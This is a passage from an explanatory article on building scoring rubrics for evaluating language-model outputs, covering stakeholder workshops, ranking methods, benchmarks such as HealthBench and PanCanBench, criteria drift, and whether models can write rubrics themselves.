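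The test was also rough, because no comparison group repeated the ratings without the briefing. Participants had 25 minutes in the second round to set 90 thresholds (18 indicators in each of five scenarios), or about 17 seconds each. Answers given that quickly could easily fail to reflect a modest change of mind. The result is a reason not to expect much from a short briefing, but it is weak evidence about longer training.

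### Voting on concrete solutions

People can call human review essential without having a specific arrangement in mind, so the researchers drafted concrete solutions for the last workshop, such as notices about data handling and a charter for governing AI. Some of the solutions drew on the lawyers' answers. Eight small groups each agreed on a score for every proposal, using 0 (unacceptable), 1 (needs rework) or 2 (satisfactory).

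Of 151 solutions, 79 passed as they stood, 26 needed rework, and only two failed. The other 44 scored well on average, but the groups disagreed enough that the researchers marked them for discussion. One of the two that failed was a proposal to record the AI's involvement in the patient's prescription or care plan. Earlier, 60% of the panel had called it essential to tell people when AI is in use, so a general wish for disclosure evidently does not settle where to disclose it.

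Participants considered feasibility when they voted on proposals, although the card sort had deliberately excluded it. Proposals for a right to human contact scored lower in the highest-stakes scenarios because participants doubted that the hospital could deliver it. Stating the model's confidence had the highest minimum of any indicator, but its 12 proposals averaged exactly 1.50, the lowest score that could count as acceptable. Three proposals for explaining how the model works in general averaged 1.83, though only 24% had called that essential. People can easily approve something harmless that nobody particularly needs, so a high vote shows that a solution is acceptable, not that it should be funded first.

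The vote also depends on who writes the proposals. The team drafted no proposals for environmental impact, so the panel could not accept one.

### Why everything looks important

The Geneva participants never had to give up one indicator to get another, so they had little reason to give a low rating to anything worthwhile. In the questionnaire before the first workshop, 13 of 29 respondents said they had never come across AI transparency, yet 25 rated it important or very important. At least nine people therefore gave a high rating to an idea that was new to them. Later, 15 of the 18 average minimums fell between 7.0 and 8.7. All 15 indicators may matter that much, but general goodwill could have produced the same ratings.

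Survey researchers have worried about this for decades. *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis* used answers from 466 US adults in 1980 to examine one explanation, that some people use rating scales to avoid difficult choices between qualities they value. Ratings can still help narrow a long list, as they did when Li and colleagues chose their workshop topics.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries, in which 36 members of the public spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing the evidence. The jurors had to choose between three systems that traded accuracy against explainability. The first explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, the second gave a partial explanation and matched the expert, and the third was more accurate than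 the expert but explained nothing.

For matching donated kidneys to patients, 13 of the 36 jurors said it was at least fairly important for the individual to receive an explanation, but only three chose a system that provided one. The other 33 (92%) chose the most accurate system, which gave no explanation, as did 31 (86%) in a scenario about diagnosing strokes. Only nine chose the most accurate system for recruitment and eight for criminal justice.

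This doesn't prove that the Geneva panel, 68% of whom called explaining the factors essential, would give up explanations too. The participants were different, and the jury organisers chose accuracy levels to make the choice clear, not to match real systems. Patients in a dermatology survey described in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* also weighed features against one another, and they gave explainability more weight (26.6%) than diagnostic accuracy (20.6%). People's choices probably depend a great deal on how much they are asked to give up. A hospital learns little by asking people to choose between accuracy and explanations if it can have a system that provides both.

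### Budgets and best-worst choices

With a longer list, researchers can force trade-offs without describing whole systems. The simplest way is to give each participant 100 points to divide among the criteria. An editor who puts 50 on "reports every vote" has 50 left for the rest. *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* warns that the results depend on which items are on the list. If someone splits accuracy into "correct names" and "correct figures", the two together may get more points than accuracy did alone.

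Best-worst scaling breaks the task into smaller choices. Participants see a few criteria at a time and pick the most and least important from each set. Each criterion's score is the number of times they picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important, all divided by the number of times it appeared. If "reports every vote" appears six times and the editor picks it as most important four times and least important once, it scores (4 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.5. *Implementing clinical guidelines for gestational weight gain care* describes a study of antenatal care practitioners that used this method to rank barriers to following guidelines, so participants could not call every barrier important.

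The answers are fairly stable when people repeat the task. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, asked one group to rank ten life values twice and another to do best-worst scaling twice, minutes apart. Agreement between the two attempts averaged 0.69 for best-worst scaling and 0.47 for ranking, where 1 means an identical order. Rankings were least consistent in the middle of the list, where people had no strong feelings. Best-worst scaling took 8.6 minutes, compared with 4.6 for ranking.

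Wording mattered at least as much as the method. When the researchers changed the labels between attempts, for example from "benevolence" to "helpful, honest, forgiving", agreement for best-worst scaling fell from 0.82 to 0.41. If a team ranks "accuracy" and later rewords it as "reports every vote", the ranking may no longer hold.

The choice of technique may matter less for a group than for one person. In *Does technique matter* (van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues, 2014), 60 students weighted 14 criteria for funding health treatments, using a five-point scale and a second method in either order. The group-average weights from the two methods correlated at between 0.71 and 0.97, depending on the second method, but the average correlation within one person was only 0.43 to 0.66. Best-worst scaling, one of the second methods, separated the most and least important criteria slightly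 less than the five-point scale did. Comparing criteria in pairs separated them most, but 14 criteria make 91 pairs, so the researchers had to arrange the criteria in a hierarchy to reduce the number of comparisons. Only 15 students tried each second method, so these results are preliminary.

Participants may also dislike the simpler methods. Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann (2025), in *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, asked 123 people in an online survey to try five methods on an imaginary treatment decision. Respondents found point allocation and best-worst scaling the least complex but the worst for expressing what they wanted. They preferred to choose between pairs of treatments that differed in two respects, such as a more effective monthly infusion and a less effective daily pill. The scenario had only three features to weigh, so the survey was unlikely to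 show the advantage best-worst scaling has with long lists.

None of these weights sets a minimum standard. Orme (2009) points out in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response* that respondents in best-worst scaling cannot say that all of the items are important, or that none are, so the lowest-ranked criterion on a list of safety checks may still be one that no hospital should skip.

A team can get around this by combining absolute and relative questions. *Standardised Outcomes in Nephrology—Polycystic Kidney Disease (SONG-PKD)*, a plan for choosing what trials of a kidney disease should measure, uses ratings from 1 to 9, a forced ranking and best-worst scaling. It aims for a core list of three to five outcomes. To make the list, an outcome needs a median rating of at least 8, a mean rating of at least 7.5, a rating of critically important from at least 75% of participants, and a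 median place better than tenth in the forced ranking. The plan also lets the researchers reset these cut-offs after seeing the scores. This is practical because nobody knows in advance how high the ratings will be, but it gives the researchers considerable influence over which outcomes make the list.

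## How does a discussion become a rubric that can be scored?

After the workshop and the ranking exercises, an editor might know that accuracy comes first but still be unable to score a summary. Somebody has to write statements that a grader can check, decide how many points each is worth and choose how to add them up. Each step makes scoring easier but also loses some of what people said in the workshop.

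### From "accuracy" to a checklist

Suppose the editor wants criteria for the accuracy of council summaries. She might proceed like this.

1. She decides who will read the summary. Participants in the workshop that Li and colleagues studied stressed length and reader engagement for a published summary, but bias and source attribution for a reporter's working copy. She chooses the published summary, so her criteria may no longer suit the reporter.
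2. She lists the ways a summary could be inaccurate, such as a missing vote, a wrong figure, an invented fact or a remark credited to the wrong councillor. A summary can also mislead when every sentence in it is true, for instance by giving a quarrel more space than the budget. That is harder to put in a list, so it will probably drop out.
3. She writes each point as a sentence that somebody else can check, such as "The summary reports the result of every vote." A grader no longer needs her judgement, but the sentence treats a vote to adjourn like a vote to close a school.
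4. She chooses the evidence. The grader needs a list of the votes, and if she takes it from the official minutes, any mistake in the minutes becomes the right answer. Workshop participants asked who counts as an expert for this purpose, and mentioned the audience, editorial staff and the legal team.
5. She decides what counts as a pass. If every vote must appear, a summary with 11 of the 12 votes fails, just like one with none.
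6. She gives each criterion points and adds them up. The total no longer shows which criteria the summary failed, so she should keep the individual results.

She can undo some of this by changing the criterion to "every important vote". The adjournment then no longer matters, but two graders may disagree about which votes are important. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) want criteria that are explicit, organised, separable and independently verifiable. Misleading emphasis fits these requirements poorly because a grader can only see it by reading the whole summary.

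### Yes or no, or a scale

A scale from 1 to 5 would give the summary with 11 votes more credit than the one with none, but graders may not agree on what a 3 means. Chen and colleagues describe research in which splitting rating scales into yes/no questions improved agreement between raters. Agreement is useful but not enough, because two graders can agree that a summary lists every vote and both overlook its slant.

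Partial credit is a compromise between passing and failing an answer that partly meets a criterion. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), a study of answers about cancer care, an answer earns full credit on some criteria if it meets them, half if it partly meets them and none if it leaves the point out. It loses half a criterion's points for an error. One answer met one of seven equally weighted criteria, partly met three and omitted three, for a score of 35.7 out of 100. With yes/no items, it would have scored 14.3 if graders counted the partly met criteria as failures, or 57.1 if they counted them as passes.

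Evaluators can also require a system to meet every criterion. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares AI systems on several medical benchmarks, explains that a system passes a PhysicianBench case only if it passes every checkpoint. This rule makes sense when one missed step ruins the work, but a council summary would fail for a missing date just as it would for an invented vote.

### Many small checks or one overall judgement

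An experienced reader may notice things that a long checklist misses. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. They instructed a language model to write documents that were excellent, good or intermediate in analytical depth, precision and four other respects. For some tasks, the lawyers scored the documents with a rubric that legal experts had written. For others, they picked the better of two documents.

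The comparisons recovered the intended order much better than the rubric scores did. Pooled across lawyers, they produced rankings with an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for the rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The gap was smaller for individual judgements. Lawyers preferred the better document in 66.9% of comparisons, while it received the higher rubric score 54.2% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

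However, the better documents also tended to be longer. The researchers had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which they reversed which document was longer, and estimated that length could account for about two thirds of the lawyers' preference above chance. The rubrics may also have covered qualities other than those the researchers varied, since about three quarters of the item-by-item comparisons between quality levels were ties. These results are a good reason to check a rubric's ranking against practitioners' overall preferences before relying on it, but they don't show that rubrics in general are unreliable.

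A comparison also doesn't show the editor whether the better of two summaries is good enough to publish, or what is wrong with the other one. Scores for individual items can help with both, but a total can hide a fatal error. *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, describes a study of a Polish exam for a procurement appeals board. An automated judge used the exam committee's criteria to score three model-written judgments and gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. The judge may have applied the criteria badly, but any scheme that only adds up points can let many small successes outweigh one disqualifying mistake. The editor can prevent this with a rule that applies regardless of the total, such as failing any summary with an invented quotation.

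### How 262 physicians wrote HealthBench

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, which tests how well chatbots handle conversations about health. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries and 26 specialties, according to *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026).

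Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark for an open-source testing toolkit, gives the example of a woman who is afraid to start insulin. A chatbot earns 7 points for explaining how to monitor her safety and 6 for addressing her fear of needles, and loses 8 for inventing clinical information.

Completeness accounts for 39% of the benchmark's criteria, accuracy for 33%, awareness of context for 16%, communication for 8% and following instructions for 4%. Because so many criteria concern completeness, a longer answer has more chances to earn points. *InclusionMed* notes that HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, adjusts its scores for length.

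The physicians divided the work and wrote criteria for particular conversations, instead of meeting in a workshop to agree on one list. This let them cover 5,000 conversations, which no group could discuss in a day, and produced far more finished criteria than Li's workshop. Each criterion could also be as specific as its conversation required.

A workshop is better at bringing out the reasons behind a criterion than having people write criteria separately. A HealthBench item consists of a sentence, a point value and some tags, so a reader can't tell why it is worth 7 points and not 4. People writing separately also repeat one another. For example, *Health-SCORE* grouped a criterion about invented patient details with another about invented laboratory results as the same kind of failure.

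HealthBench also has a subset of 3,671 conversations built around 34 consensus criteria, which describe important behaviours that physicians strongly agreed on. This short, shared list is closer to what a workshop might produce, although physicians can still disagree about whether a particular answer meets a criterion.

Writing a new rubric for every conversation is expensive. *Health-SCORE* condenses HealthBench's criteria for health data tasks, such as writing medical notes, into 29 that evaluators can reuse. A language model picks the relevant ones for each new request, and each counts for one point, positive or negative. This is much cheaper, but it discards the physicians' weights, so a formatting fault can lower the score as much as an invented test result. *Health-SCORE* mainly tests the list for training and prompting models, which is only indirect evidence that it could replace the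 original criteria for scoring.

A newsroom could combine the two approaches. It could check every summary for invented facts and misspelled names, then add a few items for each meeting, such as whether the summary reports the vote to close the school.

### How the points become a score

To score a HealthBench answer, an automated judge marks each criterion as met (z = 1) or not met (z = 0). For a negative criterion, "met" means that the answer contains the fault. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) restates the formula for an answer with m criteria, worth w₁ to wₘ points:

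score = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

An answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1. Penalties reduce the points earned but not the maximum possible points, so a bad answer can score below zero. The overall score is the average across conversations, which count equally however many criteria each has. A negative average becomes zero.

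*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead sets each negative score to zero before averaging. If one answer scores −0.5 and another 0.5, the average is 0 when the negative score is kept and 0.25 when it is first set to zero. Setting negative scores to zero first is more lenient towards a system that is usually good but occasionally dangerous, so comparing published scores requires knowing which method the evaluators used.

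The weights can matter even more. Suppose the editor uses the same formula for two summaries and deducts 6 points for crediting a remark to the wrong person. The positive points add up to 16.

| Criterion | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports every vote (+8) | Yes | No |
| Names who proposed each motion (+5) | No | Yes |
| Explains what happens next (+3) | Yes | Yes |
| Credits a remark to the wrong person (−6) | Yes | No |
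| Score | 5/16 = 0.31 | 8/16 = 0.50 |

System B scores well above System A. If the editor deducts only 2 points for the wrong name, A scores 9/16 = 0.56 and beats B. With a 3-point deduction, the two systems tie.

The summaries are the same in each case. The editor has only changed how bad she considers a misattributed remark compared with a missing vote, and a libel lawyer and a political reporter might disagree about that. Ranking exercises can show which failure worries people more, but they don't directly show how large a penalty should be. The editor can at least try several plausible weights and report whether the winner changes.

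### Drafting, polishing and merging in PanCanBench

In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) combined independent drafting with AI editing. They collected 282 questions that patients and caregivers had sent to the helpline of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, a US non-profit. Oncology fellows, doctors training as cancer specialists, then decided what a good answer should contain. The work produced 3,130 criteria in four phases.

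1. Two fellows independently drafted a rubric for each question, with sample AI answers to help them. They could award or deduct up to 10 points per item. The guidelines asked for complete sentences and yes/no scoring, so that even a pre-medical student could apply the items.
2. Two language models graded the same answers with each fellow's rubric. If their scores differed by more than 20 points out of 100, a language model reworded the rubric. The team then checked whether larger models scored at least as well as smaller ones.
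3. A language model merged the two fellows' rubrics, combining items with the same meaning and keeping the rest.
4. A third fellow decided which items to keep and set the final points.

Rewording can change what an item requires. One fellow's item, worth 10 points, stated that high-dose vitamin C has not been proven to help against cancer. One grader gave an answer full marks because it did not support the treatment, while the other gave it no points because it did not mention that the evidence was inconclusive. The reworded item requires the answer to state that the benefit is unproven. That is clearer, but an answer that merely steers the patient away from vitamin C now loses all 10 points. The third fellow could catch such a change, but only the fellow who wrote the original item knows whether it was meant to exclude such an answer.

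The merging phase also showed that fellows could weight the same criterion differently. In one example, both fellows wanted the answer to mention radiation, but one gave it 10 points and the other 2, so the third fellow had to choose a number. In a sample rubric about vitamin C, explaining how the treatment might work earns 3 points and mentioning its possible toxic effects earns 1, though a patient might reasonably prefer the reverse.

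Another sample rubric concerns a cancer that may have spread to the liver. An answer earns 10 points for saying that scans can suggest spread and loses 5 for falsely claiming that scans alone can confirm it, so an answer that says both still gains 5 points.

The check on model size is the weakest part of the process. Zhao and colleagues reason that a larger model in the same family should have more knowledge, so a sound rubric should give it a similar or higher score. This could catch a gross mistake, such as a penalty entered as a reward. But it assumes part of what the benchmark is meant to measure. If the larger model writes longer answers but gives worse advice, the check will pass a rubric that favours length and make one that penalises the bad advice look faulty.

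The check may also be too easy. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues considered other ways to create quality differences between documents, including using models of different sizes. With some of these methods, an AI judge picked the intended winner up to 90% of the time, so they chose subtler differences.

PanCanBench's results show that a high rubric score does not ensure factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score of the 22 models, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than the company's other GPT-family models. Claude models scored lowest among the proprietary systems, mainly because their short answers covered fewer of the rubric items. These models are now old, but rubric writers still cannot list every false statement an answer might contain. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a separate test that split each answer into claims and checked them. They could have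 tested the rubrics by asking fellows to rank a few answers without one, then checking whether the scores produced the same order.

### A cookbook instead of a fixed benchmark

HealthBench and PanCanBench each give everyone the same questions and criteria, but Li and colleagues designed their "cookbook" for newsrooms to adapt. The prototype consists of three computational notebooks, which combine explanations with code the reader can run and change.

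Each notebook uses a published investigation for which reporters had already extracted and checked the information. The three investigations cover federal agencies' replies to questions about their use of AI, banned goods on Amazon, and reports of unwanted sexual behaviour on apps. Each notebook introduces the evaluation, describes the data, sets out the task and the prompt, explains the metrics, compares the models' results and estimates what the test will cost to run.

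The team measured accuracy by comparing a model's answers with the reporters' own. In one notebook, they also used the entries a reporter had marked "unsure" to test how models handled uncertainty. This method takes its standard from decisions practitioners have already made, so nobody has to put the standard into words first. It works best when each question has one right answer, and the team warns in the notebooks that the reporters may have made mistakes.

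An editor can keep the test's structure and replace the prompt, models, data or metrics. The test then fits her newsroom better, but she can no longer compare her scores directly with those of a newsroom that made different changes. Li and colleagues hope that newsrooms will share enough of these tests to eventually form a broader benchmark.

So far, the cookbook covers only information extraction. The team asked workshop participants for internal data on other tasks, including summarisation. Organisations were willing to share data for research, but none agreed to make it public. An editor who wants to test council summaries would therefore have to supply the transcripts, write the criteria and choose the weights herself.

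## How do criteria depend on who writes them and whether they have seen outputs?

An editor who writes criteria for council summaries before seeing any will probably want to change them after reading fifty real ones. A resident who follows the council would have started with a different list, and a language model could produce another within seconds. In the earlier example, changing the penalty for a single error reversed the ranking of two systems, so changing the list of criteria could easily do the same. A team therefore has to decide who writes the criteria, and whether they do so before or after seeing the system's outputs.

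### Criteria drift

People need criteria to grade outputs, but they change those criteria as they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and picks the checks that agree best with those marks.

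Nine people who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. They included software engineers, startup executives and consultants. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known names from a tweet and describe each in a sentence, without treating hashtags as names.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants required the extracted names to be proper nouns. At first they failed an output if even one name wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to pass an output if most of its names were proper nouns.

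Grading also showed that participants could agree on a criterion but mean different things by it. Everyone had a rule against hashtags, but one participant wanted the model to ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character. The first participant worked out what was wrong with the check only after grading several outputs. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said another, who was unsure about the same rule.

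Graders who try to be consistent can hide the drift in their criteria. One participant admitted to giving bad grades just to match earlier ones, not because the output was bad. An editor who does this will end up with consistent grades that no longer reflect what she thinks.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time. Participants had adapted their criteria to the outputs in front of them, so a new model or a reworded prompt could start the process again. The researchers compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they read more students' work. Their study observed nine people in one short session, so it cannot show whether criteria would eventually settle.

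In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues saw the same pattern when four software engineers and two doctoral students wrote criteria for a hospital's patient-intake chatbot while reading 50 of its replies. The participants started from what they expected a good chatbot to do, then revised their criteria when the replies did not fit them. But all fifteen people in the two studies had a technical background, and none took part as a clinician. So although the studies are good evidence that criteria drift, we can infer little from them about how far a nurse's criteria would move.

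### What each group writes before seeing an output

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in practitioners' criteria. They recruited five dietitians averaging twelve years' experience, five mathematics teachers averaging eight, and ten lay users: five who had received nutrition advice and five who had been tutored or helped by a teaching assistant. None of the practitioners had written criteria for a language model before.

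Each participant worked alone with a researcher in a 90-minute online interview, so they couldn't borrow ideas from colleagues as they might in a workshop. For each of three requests in their subject, participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the request alone. They then read three answers, by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and spent about 15 minutes adding to or revising their criteria. The researchers varied the order of the requests and answers. They also had five language models complete the same two steps.

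The table paraphrases criteria from the study.

| Request | Practitioner | Lay user | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise on breakfast cereal | Recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values of fibre and protein | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assess the added sugar in detail and explain its possible impact |
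| Advise on weight loss | Do not include specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting | Give examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar | Advise against harmful or unsustainable diets |
| Give a hint for a partly solved equation | Offer another approach, such as looking for common denominators straight away | Walk the student through from the beginning and show where they are | Guide the student without solving the whole problem |

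The dietitian's sugar limit is much easier to apply than the model's criterion. A grader could check it against a food label, whereas two graders might disagree about what counts as a detailed assessment. But a specific criterion can still be wrong. One dietitian wanted the answer to tell a patient with Crohn's disease to drink half an ounce of fluid per pound of body weight. A grader could score that, but the study did not test whether other dietitians would accept it.

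Practitioners also thought about what the system should find out before giving advice. Before seeing any outputs, dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each about follow-up questions, such as ones about dietary history, while lay users and models wrote none. A system could therefore have met every criterion on a list written without dietitians, yet recommended a diet without asking what the person already eats.

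Lay users cared more about presentation than experts did. In nutrition, they wrote an average of 1.8 criteria about layout before seeing any answers, while the dietitians wrote none. The lay users wanted bullet points, headings, plain language and foods they could afford. They also wrote slightly more criteria about dietary information than the dietitians did (5.4 against 5.0). But they lacked the training to say which content would be dangerous, and they wrote no criteria about the safety of a diet, before or after reading the answers.

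The language models' criteria mostly restated the request. The models wrote an average of ten criteria about dietary information, twice as many as the dietitians, but without the dietitians' thresholds. Such criteria can catch an answer that skips part of the question, but they are less useful for telling a good answer from a mediocre one, because both will usually address the topic.

### What changed after three outputs

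The next table gives the average number of criteria per person or model, first from the request alone and then after reading the answers.

| Topic of the criteria | Practitioners | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition: understandable answer | 0 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
| Nutrition: layout | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
| Nutrition: follow-up questions | 2.6 → 0.6 | 0 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |
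| Nutrition: safety of the diet | 1.2 → 2.0 | 0 → 0 | 1.2 → 0.2 |
| Mathematics: layout | 0 → 1.8 | 1.0 → 1.6 | 0 → 0.8 |
| Mathematics: positive support | 0.8 → 1.4 | 0.2 → 0.8 | 1.0 → 0.6 |

The second number counts only criteria that people added or revised, so a fall does not mean they abandoned the earlier ones. Dietitians may have written little more about follow-up questions because they had already said what they wanted. The increases are easier to interpret. Before reading any answers, no dietitian mentioned that an answer should be easy to understand, but afterwards this was one of their two most common topics.

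Szymanski and colleagues conclude that the three groups converged, because all of them began to write criteria about features visible in the answers. After one answer opened with the verdict that the cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to give that verdict "right away". Dietitians and teachers also started asking for bulleted lists and encouragement after reading answers that had them. One model's output included praise for an answer's logical structure.

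The counts support only part of this conclusion. Practitioners did adopt the lay users' interest in presentation, and the dietitians ended up writing more about clarity than the lay users did. The models changed less consistently, writing more about layout in mathematics but less in nutrition, and less about clarity in both subjects. The groups came to cover some of the same topics but still gave them very different amounts of attention.

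Criteria from models and practitioners also continued to contradict one another after both had read the same answers. One model's criterion required the response to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try it, but a model's criterion required a breakdown of the steps that followed, which could seem like an improvement to someone who didn't know that the student was supposed to do the work.

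### Did the outputs inform people or lead them?

The answers may have reminded people of requirements they really had, which would make the criteria written afterwards better and more trustworthy. Or they may have anchored people to what the systems happened to do, so that the later criteria partly describe GPT-4o and its rivals. Szymanski and colleagues raise both possibilities and compare the second to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and does badly on new data.

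Some changes clearly came from real requirements. One dietitian had already ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting. After an answer recommended other diets she considered harmful, she added the paleo diet and carb cycling to the list. Her standard had not changed, but the answer violated it in a way she had not written down. Another dietitian required the answer to say "high" instead of "likely high" for a sugar content above 20% of the daily value.

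Other criteria are hard to explain without anchoring. In the hint task, one model wrote that the response should identify multiplying both sides by 4 as the next step, because an answer had done so. A teacher had already described another valid approach, which begins by subtracting 5. A tutor that suggested it would fail the model's criterion despite giving good help.

The same answers also led two teachers to opposite criteria for explaining quadratic equations. One decided that an explanation should not describe the discriminant, the part of the formula that shows how many solutions there are, while the other wanted its implications included. Their disagreement suggests that the outputs did not simply reveal what a good explanation needs.

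The study cannot show how much each process contributed. Everyone saw the same three answers to a request, and no comparison group spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without seeing answers, so some of the new criteria may have come from the extra time. A stronger test would give one group answers in plain paragraphs and another group the same information in bullet points. If each group then required the format it had seen, that would be good evidence of anchoring.

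Research on hiring shows that people can fit their criteria to a result they already want. In three studies in *Constructed Criteria*, participants chose between male and female applicants for gender-stereotyped jobs. They redefined the job's requirements to match whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender had. When participants committed to criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared. Nobody in the nutrition study had a similar stake in the outcome, but an editor who already prefers one company's software might.

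In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers over several rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate in their judgments. They often confused one criterion with another, and in one case they valued an answer's length and apparent effort above its factual accuracy.

It therefore makes sense to judge each change by what caused it. A criterion that someone adds after spotting an error is usually well founded, because they must already have had a standard that the output didn't meet. A criterion based on an attractive feature of an output needs more scrutiny. The most doubtful change is relaxing a criterion, as the two developers did with proper nouns. They may have realised that "all" was stricter than the job required, or they may have got used to a system that could not do better. An editor who moves from "reports every vote"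 to "reports most votes" should have to explain which of these reasons applies.

### Who should write, and when

Szymanski and colleagues propose a staged workflow.

1. Practitioners write criteria from the task alone.
2. Language models, which also see no outputs, add basic checks that an answer covers everything in the request. They can also help people turn a vague statement into one that a grader can apply.
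3. Lay users write criteria while they try out the system in ordinary usability tests.
4. If the budget allows, practitioners come back to review outputs slowly. They mark errors and omissions instead of giving quick overall scores.

The results support the first and last steps. Dietitians thought of follow-up questions before they saw any answers, but they needed to read some answers before they wrote about clarity. The advice also resembles Nguyen and colleagues' finding that seeing definitions too early narrowed people's answers.

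The third step is harder to justify. It saves money, because most teams test usability anyway, and the researchers think anchoring is less of a concern for lay users, whose role is to react to what they see. But patients who see only finished outputs have less chance to ask for something no current system provides, which is a serious loss if the team has promised them a say.

Nobody has tried the workflow in practice, and the study did not test whether any group's criteria produced more reliable scores. The researchers warn against making every criterion precise. Participants sometimes left a criterion broad on purpose to mark a point that people still needed to discuss.

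### Can a language model write the criteria?

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers gave them a short, plain instruction. That made the comparison with people fair, but we can infer little from it about what a newer model could do if given more help. Several teams studied this in 2026.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Annotators wrote rubrics for these pairs without seeing the answers. With rubrics written by models, the best judging systems picked the better answer about 58% of the time. Human rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. The gap between human and model rubrics would probably be smaller for ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately selected difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was longer or better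 formatted.

The models mainly missed requirements that the request did not state. A walking tour for elderly people, for instance, needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody asks for them. Giving the models more computing time did not solve this. Chen and colleagues also describe research in which different models wrote markedly different rubrics for the same work, although each model was consistent with itself. A team that leaves the criteria to a model therefore still influences them by choosing which model to use.

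#### Borrowing from similar questions

One remedy is to show the model what practitioners wrote for similar cases. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) does this with the physicians' rubrics from HealthBench. For each new question, it finds the 20 most similar questions and gives the model their rubrics as examples. The paper compares this with giving no examples, giving 20 random ones, and two ways of training the model further.

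The researchers tested the rubrics by using them to score answers to 300 questions and comparing the results with scores from the physicians' own rubrics. The rank correlation was 0.43 without examples, 0.47 with random examples and 0.55 with similar ones. Neither form of training did better than random examples. Similar examples also reduced the share of physicians' criteria absent from the model's rubrics from 56% to 41%, and the share of the model's criteria that matched none of the physicians' from 56% to 42%. Dhole and Agichtein call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, but some may be sensible points that the physicians left out.

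One question came from a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit. The physicians' rubric penalises advice to perform manoeuvres she could not carry out on herself. The model wrote more general items about urgency and transfer when it had no examples. Given examples, it added practical details such as preparing for transport, but like the physicians, it also counted the same point twice by rewarding advice to transfer and penalising failure to give it.

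The rubric written without examples has a worse fault, which the researchers do not discuss. It gives −5 points to the item "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". HealthBench subtracts points when an answer meets a negative item, so a safe answer would lose five. All five negative items have the same mistake. The positive items total 17 points and the negative ones −17, so an answer that did everything right would score zero. This kind of error may help explain why the average score across the 300 questions was −0.04 with these rubrics, compared with 0.37 with the physicians'. The rubric written with similar examples repeats the mistake once, in an item worth −10.

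A physician who read the list carefully would probably notice the error. Dhole and Agichtein conclude that the generated rubrics still fall short of human ones. The experiment used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might avoid such a crude error.

#### Asking one model to play several people

In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate the range of views in a group by having a model write criteria as a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. For each role, the model gets the question and a sample answer, then writes three to seven yes/no items with weights from 1 to 3. A program combines the lists and removes items with identical wording.

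One question asked for an analysis of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The rubric a model wrote in a single voice rewarded listing them all, while the combined rubric rewarded acknowledging that this was impractical and setting a narrower scope. Models often miss unstated requirements of this sort.

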